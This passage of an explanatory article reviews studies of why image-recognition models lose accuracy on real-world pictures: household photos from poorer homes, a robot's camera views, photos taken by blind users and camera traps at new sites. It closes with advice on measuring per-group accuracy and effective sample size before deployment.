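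DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. ImageNet and two other popular collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to the populations of those places. The collections' makers also searched for pictures in English, and searching for the Hindi words for "wedding" or "spices" returns quite different pictures. Income seems to matter independently of country, because accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 pictures from India.

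The objects themselves differ too. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that nappies in poorer and richer homes differ most in colour, shape and texture, while kitchen sinks differ most in shape, pose and background.

Some of the errors may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels some objects by what people use them for, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" from a poor home may show pots and pans that keep food cool. A model that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. The annotators who judged the answers all lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues think this made little difference. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) has since described 270 of Dollar Street's topics by function, and 21 people in seven countries checked the descriptions.

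Newer models still score low on Dollar Street. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained the same image-text model on three different-sized sets of captioned web pictures. They tested it on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a set of photos of 40 kinds of object taken by people in six world regions.

| Training pictures | ImageNet (%) | Dollar Street (%) | GeoDE (%) |
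|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 52.6 | 95.2 |

Both Dollar Street and GeoDE contain pictures from many countries, yet the scores on them differ by more than 40 points. Dollar Street has more classes, which makes it harder, but the scoring probably matters too. Wang and colleagues matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) reprints a published list of such matches, and many are loose. "Toys" becomes "toyshop", "ceiling" becomes "tile roof", and "washing clothes/cleaning" becomes "washing machine". If a picture shows a family washing clothes by hand, a model is marked correct only if it answers "washing machine", even though there isn't one in the picture. Poor homes presumably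 supply more of these pictures, so the list would lower their scores relative to those of richer homes even for a model that recognised everything.

This doesn't undermine the 2019 result, because DeVries and colleagues had people judge the answers instead of using the list.

### Objects shown to a robot

In *Are we done with object recognition?*, Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) tested networks on images from the cameras of the humanoid robot iCub. A person held up 200 household objects, ten from each of 20 categories, while the robot tracked and filmed them. In four separate sequences, the person rotated the object while keeping the same side facing the camera, turned it in all directions, moved it nearer and farther, and carried it around the robot so that the background changed. A fifth sequence mixed these movements.

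Eleven of the categories have close equivalents among ImageNet's classes. For these, four ImageNet-trained networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, scored about 50 to 60 points lower on the robot's pictures than on ImageNet's. The drop was larger than on ObjectNet, although the networks had only 11 names to choose from.

Pasquale and colleagues then kept each network's features and trained a simple classifier on them, using nine objects from each category and testing on the tenth. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90%, so the features must have contained much of the information needed to tell the categories apart.

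Adding more pictures of the same objects barely improved accuracy. In a test with 900 training pictures per category, using seven objects instead of one raised accuracy by more than 20 points. A robot can easily film one mug from every side, but it needs to see several mugs to recognise a new one.

To study distance and rotation, the team trained classifiers on one kind of movement and tested them on the others. The classifiers did well only on movements they had trained on. A classifier trained on objects rotating in the image plane did poorly when objects moved nearer or farther, which surprised the researchers because ImageNet's pictures vary in both ways. Training on the mixed sequence worked fairly well for every movement. Training on a few kinds of view therefore prepares a classifier poorly for others, but these experiments don't measure how much distance or rotation contributed to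 the original drop.

No one appears to have repeated the test with a model from 2025 or 2026. The gap would probably be much smaller now, since the best multimodal models of 2024 already recognised rotated objects almost as well as people did.

### Photographs by blind people

When blind people photograph a tin, they can't easily check whether its label is in the frame. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of such pictures. *ORBIT* (2021) contains 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, filmed by 67 blind or low-vision people. VizWiz-Classification contains 8,900 photographs from an app that answers blind people's questions about pictures.

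CLIP's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average on photos taken by blind and low-vision people than on two collections of web pictures. It had the same number of names to choose from in each test. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version of CLIP to 22.8 for the worst.

Part of the problem is that blind people own things that are rare online, such as guide canes and Braille displays. The captions in three large training collections mention these assistive objects about 16 times less often than other objects in ORBIT. The next table shows CLIP's accuracy on both kinds of object, first with only their names and then with five example pictures of each.

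| Objects and setting | Names only (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive objects, filmed alone | 41.8 | 86.2 |
| Other objects, filmed alone | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Assistive objects, among other items | 25.8 | 54.5 |
| Other objects, among other items | 50.9 | 69.1 |

The same group of people filmed both kinds of object, so differences between blind and sighted photographers can't explain the gap. Training on more web pictures raised accuracy on both kinds but didn't narrow the gap. Five examples nearly closed it for objects filmed alone, but a gap of about 15 points remained in cluttered scenes.

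Massiceti and colleagues also estimated the effect of each picture fault with the others held fixed. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz, and blur lowered it by 11 points in ORBIT and 1 in VizWiz. Bad framing was associated with higher accuracy in ORBIT. People had started each video with the phone close to the object, so the badly framed pictures were also the ones in which the object was largest.

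Multimodal language models do much better on clear pictures but still struggle with faulty ones. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models described 1,859 VizWiz pictures of packaged products. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Model | Clear pictures (%) | Pictures with a fault (%) | Pictures with several faults (%) |
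|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

The team kept only pictures whose product they could identify, sometimes after an online search. People can read these pictures, at least with some effort, but the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary sighted person would get them right. The clear and faulty pictures also show different products, which could explain part of the 24-point gap for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

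Naming the variety is a stricter test than ImageNet's, but it matches what users need. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people for the same study, one respondent, whose husband is allergic to peaches, described an app that mistook canned pears for canned peaches.

### Animals at new camera sites

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture when something warm moves past. Each camera's background barely changes between pictures, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular bush or rock. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this effect with cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They further trained an ImageNet network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites.

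| Input to the network | Error at known sites (%) | Error at new sites (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |

The region and the overall mix of species were similar, so neither is a likely cause. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, which suggests that the scenery and the difficulty of finding the animal caused much of it. But even with cropping, errors were more than twice as common at new sites. Lighting, camera angle and the vegetation left inside the box could all contribute.

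Later results vary. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on American pictures that was 81.8% accurate on Canadian pictures of the same species, and another that was 90% accurate at 227 stations in Gabon that weren't in its training data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes an evaluation in which camera-trap platforms missed many of the animals in users' own pictures. It concluded that most users would still have to check the predictions. These tests involved other places and species, so they don't show how a current model would do at Beery's sites.

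### Whether ImageNet gains carry over

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, further trained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical tasks. For each task, they fitted a line to the results of the networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet. The last column shows the slope multiplied by 13, for a rise from 70% to 83%.

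| Task | Slope | Gain for 13 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| Animals in camera traps | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the networks were at least 98.5% accurate on the satellite images, so they had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the result for eye disease, where varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures added about 3 points, far more than a better ImageNet network did.

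The study tests whether better networks learn new tasks better, not whether they recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures. Its camera-trap test, for instance, used only sites that were also in the training data. The networks all date from 2022 or earlier. A large CLIP model outperformed them, though it took larger pictures as input.

ImageNet scores are a better guide to results on another test when that test also consists of web pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews several such comparisons in which scores changed but the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. The ranking can also hold for household pictures. In *STAMP* (2026), the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

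Richards and colleagues compared 98 models and found that each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.46 points on ObjectNet and 1.18 on ImageNetV2, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The loose class matches may partly explain the smaller gain on Dollar Street. If the accepted answer is wrong for half of the pictures, and models never give it, only half of any real improvement shows up in the score.

### How a gap can widen while accuracy rises

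Suppose that 80% of an app's pictures come from group A and 20% from group B. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Overall (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 60 | 68 | 10 |
| New | 85 | 65 | 81 | 20 |
| Newest | 90 | 55 | 83 | 35 |

The new model is more accurate for both groups, but group A gains more. The newest model has the highest overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that figure would choose it, even though it is the least accurate of the three for group B.

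Similarly, Richards and colleagues found that as ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on Dollar Street's European pictures rose almost twice as fast as on its African ones. The gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because weak models get so few images right in any region that the gap between regions can't be large. Suppose a model gets 10% right in one region and 5% in another. If its odds of a right answer quadruple in both, its accuracies rise to 31% and 17%, and the gap grows from 5 points to 13. Dollar Street scores are low enough for this to matter, since one vision transformer in the study averaged only 23.5%. Among stronger models the gap grew much less, from an average of 14.5 points for ResNets to 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gap showed no clear trend.

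A gap of 17 points is still serious for the people it disadvantages, and neither larger models nor larger training sets reduced it in this study. Wang and colleagues later reported that increasing the training set to 100 billion pictures did reduce differences in error between groups.

Retraining on suitable pictures helped far more. When Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of the vision transformer on part of Dollar Street, its accuracy on the rest rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 percentage points to 5.5. Some of the improvement must come from learning Dollar Street's peculiar labels. But accuracy on the matching classes in GeoDE also rose, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the regional gap there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, so some of what the model learned applied beyond Dollar Street.

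### What field pictures can and cannot settle

ObjectNet gives every room and viewpoint equal weight. Pictures taken in everyday use show which conditions occur and how often. They also include objects a researcher might not think to list, such as a liquid level indicator, which beeps when a cup is nearly full. If a model fails on a fifth of the pictures people send to an app, that is a problem for users, whatever the cause.

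The reason is much harder to find because many things differ at once. A picture from a poor household may differ from a web photograph in the lighting, the object's design, the surroundings and how well the label fits. A regression can adjust for faults that someone has recorded, but the odd result for framing in ORBIT shows how an unrecorded property, the distance to the object, can reverse an effect.

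Researchers could separate some of these causes by changing one at a time. A blind person and a sighted person could photograph the same tin with one phone, then with another. Local people could name the household object in each picture before anyone runs a model. If the model's answers then matched the local names for every object except the soap, its problem would be with soap and not with poor homes in general.

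### What to measure before using a recogniser

Anyone planning to use a recogniser should first test it on a random sample of pictures from its intended users, including the dark and blurry ones. People who know the objects should decide which answers are acceptable before they see the model's answers. It also helps to have a few people name the objects from the pictures alone, since some pictures may be impossible for anyone to read.

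Evaluations should report accuracy for each group of users and each kind of object, with enough pictures to detect a difference. With 400 independent pictures per group and accuracy around 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 5.5 points. A test of this size would usually detect a real gap of 10 points, but an observed gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

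Pictures from one camera or one person are not independent. If each of several cameras supplies $m$ pictures, and the model's results on two pictures from the same camera have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pictures are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 cameras, 20 pictures from each and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 pictures are worth about 417, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% grows from 1.8 points to 3.8. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) handles this by resampling whole camera sites, instead of single pictures, when it calculates confidence intervals.

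For the same reason, any pictures used to adapt the model should come from different homes, people or sites than the test pictures. If Beery's network had been tested only at the sites where it was trained, its error rate would have seemed to be 19%. Conditions also change after the first test, as vegetation grows or people buy new products. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues for evaluating models throughout a deployment.

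Finally, the test should count confident wrong answers separately from requests for another picture. A blind person holding a tin of fruit can turn it round for another picture in a few seconds, but could have an allergic reaction if the model misidentifies the contents.
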